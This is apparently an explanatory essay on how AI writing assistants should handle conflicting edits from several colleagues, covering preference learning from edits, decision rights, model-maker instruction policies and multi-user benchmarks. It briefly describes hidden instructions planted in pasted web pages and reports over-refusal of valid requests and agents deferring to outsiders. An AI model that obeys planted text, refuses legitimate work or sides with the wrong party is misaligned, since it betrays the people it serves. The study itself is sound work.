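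If Ben confirms that his conditions can go outside the summary, the assistant can now satisfy everyone by writing 80 words for the box and 120 for the email, with the conditions in full beneath both. Averaging the three lengths would have produced 133 words, which would not fit in the box and would probably have left out some of the conditions.

Suppose Ben deleted "the fastest on the market" because he had seen no proof, and Chloe restored it because an engineer had told her about a test. They disagree about a fact, so the assistant can ask for the test report. If the engineers compared the product with only three rivals, naming those rivals in the sentence may satisfy both of them. If there was no proper test, Ben still has a duty to keep unproven claims out and Chloe still wants the product to sound exciting, so someone has to decide between them.

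The three openings are harder to reconcile. Ana may be writing for existing customers who want to know what the product does, Ben for shops that need dates and countries, and Chloe for people who have never heard of the company. Ben's details could move to the second sentence without much loss. But if everyone gets the same announcement, Ana and Chloe still want different first sentences, and understanding their reasons doesn't resolve that conflict.

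### Learning what one person prefers

When an edit does express a lasting preference, the assistant can use it next time. Most research on how to do this assumes a single user. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) set out the problem in a form that later work has adopted, called PRELUDE. In each round, the user supplies a context, such as an article to summarise, and the assistant writes a draft. The user then edits the draft into a version they like, guided by a preference that the assistant can't see. Each round is scored by the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the user's version, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The assistant tries to keep the total across all rounds as low as possible.

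Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged. When the user edits a draft substantially, the assistant asks the model to describe a preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points, brief". It stores this description with a numerical representation of the context. For a new request, the assistant finds the most similar past contexts, asks the model to merge their descriptions, and uses the result to write the new draft. If the user barely changes a draft, the assistant stores the preference it used, since that preference evidently worked. The section on memory covers where to keep such descriptions and whose work they should affect.

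The researchers tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarizing five kinds of document and writing emails from four kinds of notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user had a fixed preference for each kind of document, such as news stories retold for young children and Wikipedia pages summarized as bullet points. The researchers didn't tell the assistant which kind of document it had, or that the user's preference depended on the kind. When they just asked GPT-4 to edit a draft, it always changed something, so they had the simulated user first decide whether the draft was acceptable and edit it only if it was not.

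| Method | Total editing, summaries | Total editing, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, using the five most similar contexts | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Assistant given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails, but it still did much worse than a model given the user's true preference. The most common failure was in explaining the edits. For instance, the model often missed that the user wanted the text to be brief.

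The second row is the most useful for a shared document. Summaries from an assistant that pooled all past edits, regardless of document type, needed 20% more editing than summaries from one that learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that the assistant settled on one style, so its summaries were further from what the user wanted whenever the user preferred another. Pooling helped a little with emails, where preferences may have differed less.

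In a small check, seven real people compared pairs of texts and favoured CIPHER's over the best rival method's in 11 of 15 cases. But the researchers told them which preference to judge by, so this doesn't show that CIPHER can discover what real people want. A stylistic preference also drove every edit the simulated user made, so none of the edits corrected a fact or met a legal duty. If the assistant applied CIPHER to Ben's deletion of "the fastest on the market", it might record that he "prefers modest claims" and then tone down a claim he could easily prove.

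### A preference, a demonstration or a cost

CIPHER writes notes for the model to read. Developers can also use edits to retrain the model, but then they have to decide what an edit is evidence of. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three answers, and Ben's expansion of the summary from 120 words to 200 can be read in each way. As a demonstration, it shows the text the assistant should have written. As a preference, it shows only that Ben prefers the longer version, and both versions may be poor. As a cost, it shows that the draft needed 80 words of editing.

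Their setting has two stages. The developer first trains the model on a collection of past drafts and edits, and then measures how much editing its new drafts need. To prove anything about this, Misra and colleagues have to assume that users edit in a reasonably orderly way. Write *q(y′ | x, y)* for the probability that a user who receives draft *y* in context *x* turns it into *y′*, and *π\*(y | x)* for the probability that an ideal assistant would write *y*. Their main assumption, the balance equation, is

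*q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)*

One assumption is that if an ideal assistant would write the short summary three times as often as the long one, a user is three times as likely to change the long one into the short one as the reverse. Another is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some minimum chance, *γ*, of turning it into the best possible response in a single edit.

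If the developer treats edits as demonstrations, more data helps only up to a point, because the guarantee allows for a remaining error that depends on *1 − γ* and on how far the original model was from ideal. If people stop editing halfway, the model learns to write half-corrected drafts. Treating edits as preferences avoids this limit, because *y′* only has to be better than *y*, but the past drafts must be varied enough to show the model what to avoid. Learning from cost does not need the balance equation, and it works best when editing costs follow a simple pattern and the original model already writes good drafts some of the time.

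Misra and colleagues adapted the PRELUDE tasks for their experiments, again with language models playing the users. A thorough user edited for every item in its preference, while a partial user edited for only a random few. The test afterwards always used the thorough user. The figures below show the average amount of editing per draft as a fraction of the draft's length.

| Training | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
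|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, training on a partial user's edits as demonstrations was nearly useless, as the theory predicts. Training on edits as preferences worked better with partial users, but with a thorough user it produced worse summaries than no training, which the theory doesn't obviously explain. The last row comes from an assistant that had all three trained models available and learned during use which one's output needed the least editing. It was never the best of the five, but it avoided the worst failures. Training on both kinds of evidence together avoided them about as well. Misra and colleagues did not test learning from cost because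 it was too hard to implement.

Teams probably contain many partial editors. The studies of territory found that co-writers often hold back from changing a colleague's text, so the version they leave may be well short of the one they want. This is a reason not to treat their edits as demonstrations. Judging an edit's importance by the effort it took has a different weakness. By word count, Ben's 80 words of conditions matter sixteen times as much as his deletion of "the fastest on the market", although the deletion may be what protects the company from a lawsuit.

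### When several unnamed people edit

Misra and colleagues allow edits from many users, from which the model is supposed to learn general preferences. That can work when people mostly agree. Their main results held when they tested their trained models on a second simulated user, but that user had the same preferences as the first.

Suppose instead that Ana always cuts 200-word summaries to 80 words, Ben always expands 80-word summaries to 200, and each handles half the drafts. If the log leaves out their names, the developer sees only that long drafts become short half the time and short drafts become long half the time. The left side of the balance equation is then ½ divided by ½, or 1, so an ideal assistant would write the two lengths equally often. The developer has treated Ana and Ben as one user who doesn't care about length, although both care a great deal.

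If Ana handles two thirds of the drafts, the ratio becomes 2, and the ideal assistant would write the short summary twice as often. This is only because she opens more documents, not because more people want the short summary or because her reasons are better.

With three people, there may be no imaginary user who fits the edits. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each write an opening. From best to worst, Ana ranks them Ana's, Ben's, Chloe's; Ben ranks them Ben's, Chloe's, Ana's; and Chloe ranks them Chloe's, Ana's, Ben's. Each person replaces the opening in a draft with the one directly above it in their own ranking. Two people will then replace Ben's opening with Ana's, two will replace Chloe's with Ben's, and two will replace Ana's with Chloe's, while nobody makes the reverse changes. To satisfy the balance equation, Ana's opening would have to be better than Ben's, Ben's better than Chloe's,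 and Chloe's better than Ana's. The preferences in the anonymous log are circular even though each person's ranking is consistent, as can also happen with majority votes.

Looking up similar contexts, as CIPHER does, would not solve the problem, because Ana and Ben edit the same kind of summary for the same kind of announcement. The assistant would retrieve both "keep it under 80 words" and "include all the conditions" and ask the model to merge them. If Ana happened to edit the announcements for Europe and Ben those for Asia, the assistant could also wrongly conclude that Europeans get short summaries, and the edits would seem to support this until Ana and Ben swapped regions.

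### What names repair

Attribution, a record of who made each edit, removes the ambiguity when two people's edits conflict. With names, the assistant can see that one editor always shortens the text and another always lengthens it. It can also count people as well as edits, tell whether a colleague reversed an edit or the original editor changed their mind, and identify whom to ask.

The names don't have to be real to distinguish two people's edits. In vapor, a shared editor for people and AI agents, a user who hasn't signed in appears under an invented animal name, such as Curious Ladybug, and keeps the same name across documents. But the browser stores the name, so somebody who edits from both a laptop and a phone would presumably look like two people.

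The assistant can also attribute a change to the wrong person. Most research on learning from edits assumes that a person is correcting the assistant's draft, but Ben was editing Chloe's version. If the assistant compares Ben's text with its own original, it will credit him with Chloe's changes as well. It has to compare each version with the one before it.

The person who makes a change isn't always the person who wanted it. An assistant may have typed the words at Ana's request, or a trainee may have entered a manager's handwritten corrections. In Lehmann's groups, one member often accepted a suggestion that another had requested. A useful log would record who asked for the change, who wrote the words and who approved them.

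Keeping a separate record for each person also leaves the assistant with less evidence about each one. If it has 30 edits from three colleagues, it may have only ten from Ben, and perhaps two of those concern summaries. Until it has more of his edits, it could use his colleagues' edits as a guide to his preferences, which is reasonable for spelling but risky for legal wording.

Knowing who made an edit doesn't tell the assistant why they made it or whether it was sincere. Someone who expects the assistant to compromise may ask for more than they want. Even from a complete and honest record, the assistant would learn only that Ana and Chloe will each replace the other's opening. To choose between the openings, it needs to know whether either of them has the right to decide.

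## Deciding who has authority over which part of the document

A decision right is one person's recognised authority to settle a given kind of question, such as legal wording. Most teams have unwritten decision rights, which people learn by watching what happens when a colleague oversteps. An assistant new to the document hasn't seen this happen, so someone has to tell it who decides what.

### Five candidates for the last word

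A team could give the final decision to the requester, the document's owner, the most senior person, the expert on the disputed point, or whoever will answer for the text once it is out. Ana is both requester and owner in the launch example, so to separate those roles, suppose that Chloe makes the request instead, and that the head of sales, who outranks all three and likes bold claims, has joined the document.

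Ben deleted "the fastest on the market", but Chloe and the head of sales want it back. Ben and Chloe also disagree about style. Chloe addresses the reader as "you", and Ben has changed this to "the customer" throughout.

| Who has the last word | The claim about speed | "You" or "the customer" |
|---|---|---|
| The requester | Chloe keeps it, but Ben would have removed it if he had asked | Chloe keeps "you", but Ben would have changed it |
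| The owner | Ana decides, perhaps without knowing the law on advertising | Ana decides, along with every other question of wording |
| The most senior person | The head of sales keeps it without having seen a test | The head of sales decides, and may never have written an announcement |
| The expert | Ben knows whether it is lawful, but an engineer knows whether it is true | Chloe keeps "you" |
| Whoever answers for the text | Ben removes it if complaints come to him | Ana or Chloe decides, depending on who hears from customers that the text is cold |

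Giving the requester authority over the text is convenient because they are present and will review the result, but authority then passes to whoever asked most recently. That is little better than letting the last person to type decide. The requester has a stronger claim to decide what the assistant works on in that session, such as which paragraphs it edits.

In most editors, the owner is whoever created the file, who may be a trainee who opened a blank page before the first meeting. Still, a document usually has one owner and everybody can see who it is, so the owner is a reasonable fallback for questions that nobody else has the authority to decide.

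Rank is a reasonable basis for deciding some questions. The head of sales may well be the right person to decide whether a better headline is worth some risk to the company, but their rank is no evidence about whether the product is faster than its rivals.

Expertise and responsibility are both reasons to give Ben authority over the claim about speed, but each has a weakness. Ben is an expert on advertising law, but he knows no more than Chloe about how fast the product is. Being responsible for a text gives someone good reason to be careful, but it can also make them too careful. If Ben has to deal with any complaint while Ana gets the credit for a successful launch, he loses nothing by deleting every lively sentence in the announcement.

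### Why one ranking of people isn't enough

Most people who knew the team would want Ben to decide legal questions and Chloe to decide style, but no single ranking allows that. If Ben ranks higher, the unproven claim is removed, but "you" also becomes "the customer". If Chloe ranks higher, both "you" and the claim stay. Adding the head of sales to the ranking doesn't help, because Ben still has to rank above or below Chloe.

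Authority by subject avoids this. Ben's deletion of five words turns out to raise four questions, and they don't all belong to him.

| Question | Who settles it | How far the right goes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product faster than its rivals? | Nobody's rank does; the engineers' test report does | Anyone can produce the report |
| May the company publish this claim? | Ben | He can rule a wording out but can't choose its replacement |
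| Is a lawful but risky claim worth making? | Ana | She chooses among the wordings Ben allows |
| How should the sentence read? | Chloe | She writes it, within what Ben and Ana have settled |

The same approach partly resolves the conflict over the openings. Ana can decide which readers the announcement is for, and Chloe can decide how to write for them. If Ana chooses people who have never heard of the company, the assistant should start from Chloe's paragraph about a customer with a problem. If Ana chooses existing customers, the assistant should start from Ana's paragraph, and Chloe can still rewrite the sentences.

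Dividing authority by subject is difficult because subjects overlap. Ben might argue that "you" turns a general description into a promise to each reader, and he might be right. If the assistant treats every edit Ben calls legal as a legal edit, he controls the whole document, but if it judges his labels for itself, it makes a decision nobody authorized it to make. It could ask Ben to name the specific legal risk and, if Chloe disputes it, refer the question to Ana. A team therefore needs one person to settle disputes about who has authority over an edit, and the document's owner is the obvious choice.

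### One boss or several

Managers disagreed about who should have authority over what long before AI assistants existed. In 1916 Henri Fayol, a French mining executive, set out the rule of unity of command, which says an employee should take orders for any one action from only one boss. Fayol expected two bosses to contradict each other and leave the employee unsure whom to obey. He knew of and rejected the opposite approach, which Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, had proposed in *Shop Management* in 1903. Taylor thought no foreman could know everything about a machine shop, so each worker should answer to eight specialists, including one for the speed of the machines, one for repairs and one for inspection.

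Taylor's plan is based on the assumption that the specialists' orders will seldom concern the same thing, and Fayol's rule on the assumption that they often will. Taylor's view supports letting Ben and Chloe each direct a shared assistant on their own subject, but on Fayol's view this would cause trouble in any sentence that makes a legal claim and also raises a question of style. But because Fayol's rule applies to one action at a time, a team can largely follow it by having one person decide each question.

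Companies tried something similar in the 1970s with the matrix organisation, in which an employee reports to two managers, such as one for a product and one for a profession. In 1978, Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence, who studied such companies, described power struggles and slow decisions. A small team is probably better off with three or four clear decision rights than with twenty.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide well

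Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose a project, and nobody can write the right choice into a contract beforehand. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are disastrous. By making an effort, the boss learns which are good with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts, because their interests overlap enough to make this better than choosing blindly.

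Let *b* be what the subordinate gains from his favourite project, and *βb* what he gains on average from hers, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If the boss has formal authority, he can expect, before counting the cost of his effort,

*Eβb + (1 − E)eb*

Knowing the answer is therefore worth *(1 − E)b* to him, because it makes a difference only when she doesn't know it. If he has formal authority instead, he can expect

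*eb + (1 − e)Eβb*

and knowing the answer is worth *(1 − βE)b*.

Suppose *β* is 0.5 and Ana looks into 80% of legal questions herself, so *E* is 0.8. If Ana has the final say, knowing the law on a point is worth 0.2*b* to Ben. If he has the final say, it is worth 0.6*b*, three times as much, even if Ana checks just as often. The model therefore predicts that Ben will research claims more carefully if the decision is his. The drawback for Ana is that she gets Ben's preferred wording when they disagree and both know the facts.

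A shared assistant makes it easier for Ana to look things up, which raises *E* and gives Ben less reason to do the work. That would do more harm than good if a quick answer from the assistant replaced a lawyer's proper research.

The assistant can also acquire real authority. If Ana accepts forty suggestions without reading them, the assistant has made those decisions, even though she has the formal right to make them. Aghion and Tirole expect an overloaded boss to lose real authority to subordinates, and a page full of pending suggestions can easily overload someone. But their basic model has only two people, so it doesn't explain how an assistant should treat Ben and Chloe when both instruct it.

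### Several principals and one agent

Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston modelled that situation in *Common Agency* (1986). Several principals want different things from one agent and can't observe exactly what it does. Each separately offers a payment that depends on the results. The agent adds up the offers and does whatever suits it best.

Bernheim and Whinston prove that the principals get the agent's chosen action at the lowest possible cost, but that the action may be wrong for the group. The outcome is efficient only if the principals, acting together, could have obtained the ideal action at the ideal cost.

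In the model, influence costs money, so the size of an offer indicates how much the person cares. An assistant with no interests of its own needs no such inducement to write 80 words or 200, and Ana and Ben can each type "this is essential" for free. If the assistant responded to the total pressure on it, whoever pressed harder would get the decision, a problem discussed in the section on exaggerated corrections. Ana and Ben have less reason to press if the assistant knows who decides what.

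When each colleague has a separate agent, as in Amazon's account of Quick, a model with several principals fits better. In *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026), each principal designs incentives for a separate team while competing with the others. Whether one principal's scheme works can depend on what the others have chosen, and Roberson revisits an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which a tiny change to one scheme can make another unworkable. That example has no exact equilibrium, though it does have one that allows small failures of the incentives. These models describe rivals with private information, so they apply only loosely to colleagues, but they suggest that Ana and Ben can't each perfect their own agent's instructions and expect the two agents to fit together, so somebody has to set rules for the document as a whole.

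### Precedence rules and priority weights

Those rules can take two main forms. Under a precedence rule, one person's correction always overrides another's when they conflict. A priority weight is a number for how much one person's satisfaction counts when the assistant trades it against another's. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, put both into one formula. The assistant should choose the action *a* that gives

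*max Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C, Π)*

For a shared document, *a* is a version of the text, and *Uᵢ* measures how well that version serves person *i*, given that person's private information *Cᵢ* and level of authority *pᵢ*. Each person also has a priority weight *wᵢ*, which someone sets from outside. The sum runs over all users.

The second half limits the choice to the set *F* of permitted actions, which depends on the shared information *C* and an explicit policy *Π*. The policy contains two kinds of hard constraint, which the assistant may not break however large the sum is. The assistant may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and it may not reveal private information to anyone the policy doesn't authorise to see it.

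Precedence and weights can lead to different texts. Suppose the company has tested the product against its previous model, so "twice as fast as our last model" is a third possible wording. Here are some invented scores out of ten, with half the total weight for Ben and a quarter each for Ana and Chloe.

| Text | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The fastest on the market" | 8 | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
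| No claim about speed | 3 | 10 | 0 | 5.75 |
| "Twice as fast as our last model" | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

A precedence rule in Ben's favour removes the claim, because that is his first choice. The weights select the comparison with the last model, which Ben likes nearly as much and the other two like far more. If Ana and Chloe split the remaining weight equally, Ben would need more than 73% for the weights to remove the claim. If he scored the comparison at 9.9, he would need more than 98%. No fixed weight therefore reproduces a precedence rule in every case. Precedence ignores how much people care, so someone who is almost indifferent can overrule a colleague who minds a great deal.

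Weights cause a different problem. If everyone has equal weight and two more copywriters who share Chloe's scores join the document, "the fastest on the market" totals 38 points and the comparison with the last model totals 36. The assistant then restores "the fastest on the market", which the lawyer scored at zero, because the company hired more copywriters. If the claim breaks the law, the copywriters' support is not a legal defence, and the customers it misleads have no weight in the decision.

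Ben's veto deals with both problems by removing "the fastest on the market" from *F*. The assistant then uses the weights to choose between the two remaining texts, and the comparison wins easily, with or without the extra copywriters. Hard constraints suit legal duties and confidential information, where the assistant shouldn't make any trade-offs. Weights suit tone and length, where a small loss for one person may be worth a large gain for another. However, using weights requires scores, which somebody has to obtain and people may inflate.

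In one of their tests, Yang and colleagues gave each simulated user an authority level from 1 to 10. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new AI model, while an engineer wants to carry on and write about it on a personal blog. The assistant should follow the chief executive. One number per person is enough in this case because the chief executive is responsible for the company's strategy. A single number would fail for Ben and Chloe for the same reason that a ranking does. Yang and colleagues leave task-dependent weights to future work.

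In principle the extension is simple. Each person gets a separate weight for each subject *k*, and the assistant maximises

*Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖUᵢₖ(a), subject to a ∈ F*

Ben's weight could then be high for refund conditions and close to zero for the choice between "you" and "the customer". This assumes that the assistant can score his satisfaction with each subject separately and add up the scores, which is doubtful when one sentence covers several subjects.

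### What developers tell their models

Companies that make AI models publish rules on whose instructions a model should follow. They wrote these rules mainly for conversations with one user, so applying them to a shared document takes some interpretation.

Anthropic's ranking of itself, operators and users doesn't distinguish between Ana, Ben and Chloe, who are all users. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls the ranking "not a strict hierarchy", and users have some rights that operators can't override.

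The more important rule for shared documents is that Claude should treat instructions in text it reads while working, such as files, search results and forwarded emails, as information it need not obey. Suppose Chloe leaves a comment asking for a punchier introduction, and Ana then asks Claude to revise the document. The comment helps Claude work out how to carry out Ana's request, but it isn't a command. If Chloe typed the same words into the assistant's own panel, she would have the authority of a user giving an instruction.

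Without this rule, anyone who could add text to a document could give the assistant orders, including a journalist with permission to comment or an attacker who hid instructions in a pasted web page. But the rule also leaves the requester in charge unless someone states otherwise.

An operator can state otherwise. According to Askell and colleagues, operators can widen or narrow the trust that Claude gives users, though they can't give users more trust than operators have. They can tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupations, and could presumably also tell it that Ben decides legal claims and Chloe decides tone. But the operator of a document editor is probably the company that makes it. Ana's employer can assign decision rights only if the editor has a setting for them and passes that setting to the model.

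Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be warier of unverified messages that loosen the limits on its behaviour than of ones that tighten them. The same caution would be useful in a document. If Chloe writes "Legal has approved this", the assistant should check with Ben before restoring the claim. If she writes "Legal wants this out", it can suggest the deletion straight away, because it would do little harm if she were wrong.

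OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets five levels of authority for instructions: root, system, developer, user and guideline. All users have the same level, and when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This is sensible when one person changes their mind. But if Ana asks for 80 words and Ben then asks for 200 in the same conversation, the rule, read literally, requires 200 because Ben asked second. The model also may not receive the two requests as messages from separate users. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had a single role for users, so the researchers had to write the speakers' names into the text.

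OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version somewhat changes OpenAI's order of authority, which the company calls the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". A developer who wants the model to treat Ben as outranking Ana on legal wording but not on length should write that into the instructions rather than count on the model to know it.

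The 2025 version has a useful pattern for this. Quoted text, files and search results have no authority by default, unless someone with authority grants them some. In one example, a developer gives a shop's assistant a note of a customer's preferences and tells it to follow those about style but ignore any that affect the substance of its replies. The customer wants every reply to end with thanks for shopping at the store, and wants free shipping on request. The correct reply thanks the customer and refuses the free shipping.

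Ana could do the same by writing, "Follow Chloe's comments on tone and Ben's on legal claims, and show me anything else." Her actual request, to take everyone's edits into account, also gives her colleagues some authority but doesn't specify how much. OpenAI allowed for such vague requests in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a model may treat relevant material it retrieves as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. On that basis, the assistant could correct a spelling mistake Chloe pointed out in a comment, but it should ask Ana before following a comment that tells it to delete the refund conditions.

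### Rank, knowledge and the right to object

Writing authority into software can make a bad hierarchy worse. Suppose an intern ran the speed test and knows that the product came second. She deletes "the fastest on the market", and the head of sales restores it. An assistant that follows rank will keep the false claim and overrule the only person who knows it is false.

The intern could have lost this argument without the assistant too, but she might have caught Ana in the corridor, or Ben might have seen the phrase come and go and wondered why. The assistant can discard her edits in a second, in every document she works on, before anyone has seen them. Junior people already hold back. Students told Wang, Tan and Lu, for example, that they didn't like to change their advisers' words. If the assistant routinely overrode junior people, they would have even less reason to speak up or to find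 things out, much like the subordinate Aghion and Tirole describe.

Assigning authority by subject reduces the danger, since Ben's veto comes from his job and would apply to the head of sales too. Some danger remains because senior people usually decide who gets which subject, and they may keep the important ones for themselves.

One reply is that the assistant should take authority only from an explicit policy and never infer it from job titles or manner. Yang and colleagues warn that without a rule for settling conflicts, models may favour assertive wording or people in frequently seen roles, which would also disadvantage interns. A written policy also gives people something definite to object to. OpenAI defends its own published rules partly on this ground in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), arguing that people need to understand how a model is treating them in order to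 question unfairness, and that publishing rules forces any change to be explicit. This argument applies to a company's list of decision rights only if interns can read the list. An explicit policy can still be a bad one, such as "the head of sales decides everything".

Delegation helps people who are better informed more directly. Ana could give the intern the right to settle what the announcement says about the test, for this document and until the launch, without changing anybody's rank. The assistant should record who granted the right, what it covers and when it ends. It would be sensible to copy Anthropic's limit on operators, who cannot grant more authority than they have. But Ana has to know that the intern ran the test and be willing to give up some authority.

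The right to contest a decision covers cases that nobody foresaw, and it requires the assistant to separate evidence from preference. The head of sales may be entitled to choose a bolder sentence over a duller one, but not to decide whether the product is actually faster. When the intern attaches the test results, the assistant should show them to the person deciding before it restores the claim. It should also keep her deletion visible as a suggestion and name the rule it applied, so that she can challenge either the sentence or the rule. If she does, someone other than the head of sales should hear the challenge. That could be Ben, who can rule out a claim that the company's own test contradicts.

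Too many challenges would bring back the slow decisions that Davis and Lawrence described. A team could limit challenges by reopening a settled question only when somebody brings new evidence or shows that the decider has gone beyond their subject. Chloe couldn't then keep reopening the choice between "you" and "the customer" just because she dislikes the result. An intern may be too nervous to challenge the head of sales in front of everyone. The assistant could pass on the test results without naming who attached them, though in a small team people would probably guess who it was.

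## Testing whether models follow the right person

Suppose Ana has instructed her team's assistant that Ben decides on legal claims and Chloe decides on tone. She would expect it to delete "the fastest on the market" if Ben asks, even if Chloe objects, but it may not. Researchers have measured how often models get this wrong by staging disputes with a known right answer.

### Why a clear rule may not be enough

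A chat model receives its input as a series of messages, each with a role. The "system" role usually contains instructions from the company running the product, and the "user" role contains what the person types. Colleagues usually have to share a single user role, so the model must work out from the wording where one person's request ends and another's begins.

Training gives a model little practice at following the right person when people disagree. As Yang and colleagues explain, developers first train a model on single requests paired with good replies, then adjust it using people's judgements of which of two replies is better. The second step usually reduces those judgements to one score for how much a typical user would like a reply. It is not obvious how such data could show that a reply was right because it satisfied Ben and disappointed Chloe.

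Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that the same kind of training gives agents a habit of deferring to whoever is speaking. They studied agents that negotiate with an outsider on someone's behalf, and found that this habit leads the agent to give way to the outsider. In a shared document, the habit would presumably favour whoever makes the request.

### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Muses-Bench, gives a model instructions from two to ten simulated employees at once, each with one of the authority levels mentioned earlier. For writing tasks, the model is prompted to satisfy everyone if it can and otherwise to follow the person with more authority. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model applies a rule it has been given, which is easier than working out who is in charge.

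Two scores measure how well a model follows instructions. For the selection score, the model reads 304 scenarios and lists the requests it accepts and refuses. The score is twice the number of requests it rightly accepts, divided by the sum of the number it accepts and the number it should have accepted. If three requests deserve acceptance and the model accepts two of them and one it should have refused, it gets 4/6, or 67 out of 100. Obeying the wrong person and turning away the right one both lower the score. For the execution score, the model writes the replies, and code checks simple requirements such as a word limit.

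The researchers tested 26 models. These are some of the scores they published in 2026, including the highest and lowest in each column.

| Model | Selecting the right requests | Carrying them out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 |

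A model can get a low selection score by refusing valid requests, as well as by obeying the wrong people. GPT-5.2 accepted only 46% of the requests it should have accepted, so excessive refusal was a large part of its problem.

Execution was worse when the instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 when requests agreed and 86.8 when they conflicted. Qwen3.5-397B fell from 92.4 to 82.0, and GLM-5.3 from 94.2 to 91.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that models need to get better at settling conflicts. That is probably right, but their follow-up tests suggest that conflict isn't the only reason scores fell.

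In those tests, four models received requests from the same scenarios, one person's at a time. The fall should have disappeared if conflict were its only cause.

| Model | Fall with everyone's requests present | Fall with one person's request at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 points | 20.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.6 points | 5.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 points | 8.7 points |
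| Qwen3-30B | 8.8 points | none (a rise of 4.3) |

Conflict seems to explain all of Qwen3-30B's fall in score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did just as badly on the conflict scenarios without the disagreement, which suggests that those scenarios contain harder instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the four models tested without the disagreement, so we don't know how much of its 7.4-point fall came from conflict.

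### Spelling out the policy or filtering the requests

If the assistant keeps obeying the wrong person, Ana could write a fuller policy, but she should compare results with and without it, because a longer policy can evidently reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested a fuller policy on the same four models, adding a register of verified identities, roles and authority levels, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on conflicting requests rose from 60.2% to 67.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 73.7% to 68.0%. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

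The researchers also used software to pass the model only the requests from the people with the most authority. GPT-4o-mini improved from 49.5% to 64.8%. Qwen3-30B got slightly worse, though again that could be chance. The researchers suggest that filtering can remove context the model needs. The filter also started with information about whose requests should win. When authority depends on the subject, software would first have to classify each edit as being about law or tone. If it then discarded everything Chloe wrote about a legal sentence, it would lose her spelling corrections too.

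A simpler change, labelling each request, may help more. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and fewer than five. When told to follow whichever instruction came first, GPT-4o did so in 47% of replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 45%. When the researchers labelled the instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and used those labels in the rule, the rates rose to 75% and 78%. Ana could head each request "Legal (Ben)" or "Tone (Chloe)" and use those headings in her policy.

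Labels don't make a model reliable, however. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026) reports on 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the prompt gave each instruction a priority number, none of the models followed even a two-level ranking in at least 95% of usable replies.

### Moving the authority check into code

If a model can't be trusted to remember who outranks whom, ordinary software can look it up. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system on this principle in June. It has four modules:

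1. The Gatekeeper, which is ordinary code, reads each person's authority and permissions from a list.
2. The Mediator, a call to a language model, receives the ranks as fixed facts and plans what to do with each request. If a senior person wants a letter to end "Yours sincerely" and a junior one wants "Best regards", the senior wins. A third person's request for bullet points can still go ahead, because it doesn't clash.
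3. The Workers are separate model calls, one per person. Each sees only that person's request and the Mediator's guidance on it.
4. The ComplianceChecker, also ordinary code, tests each reply against the stated requirements and sends failures back for revision.

The table shows accuracy on Muses-Bench's conflicting instructions, in per cent.

| Model | One model handling everyone | Harness-MU before the checker steps in | Harness-MU in full |
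|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87 | 93 | 97 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85 | 90 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 89 | 92 |
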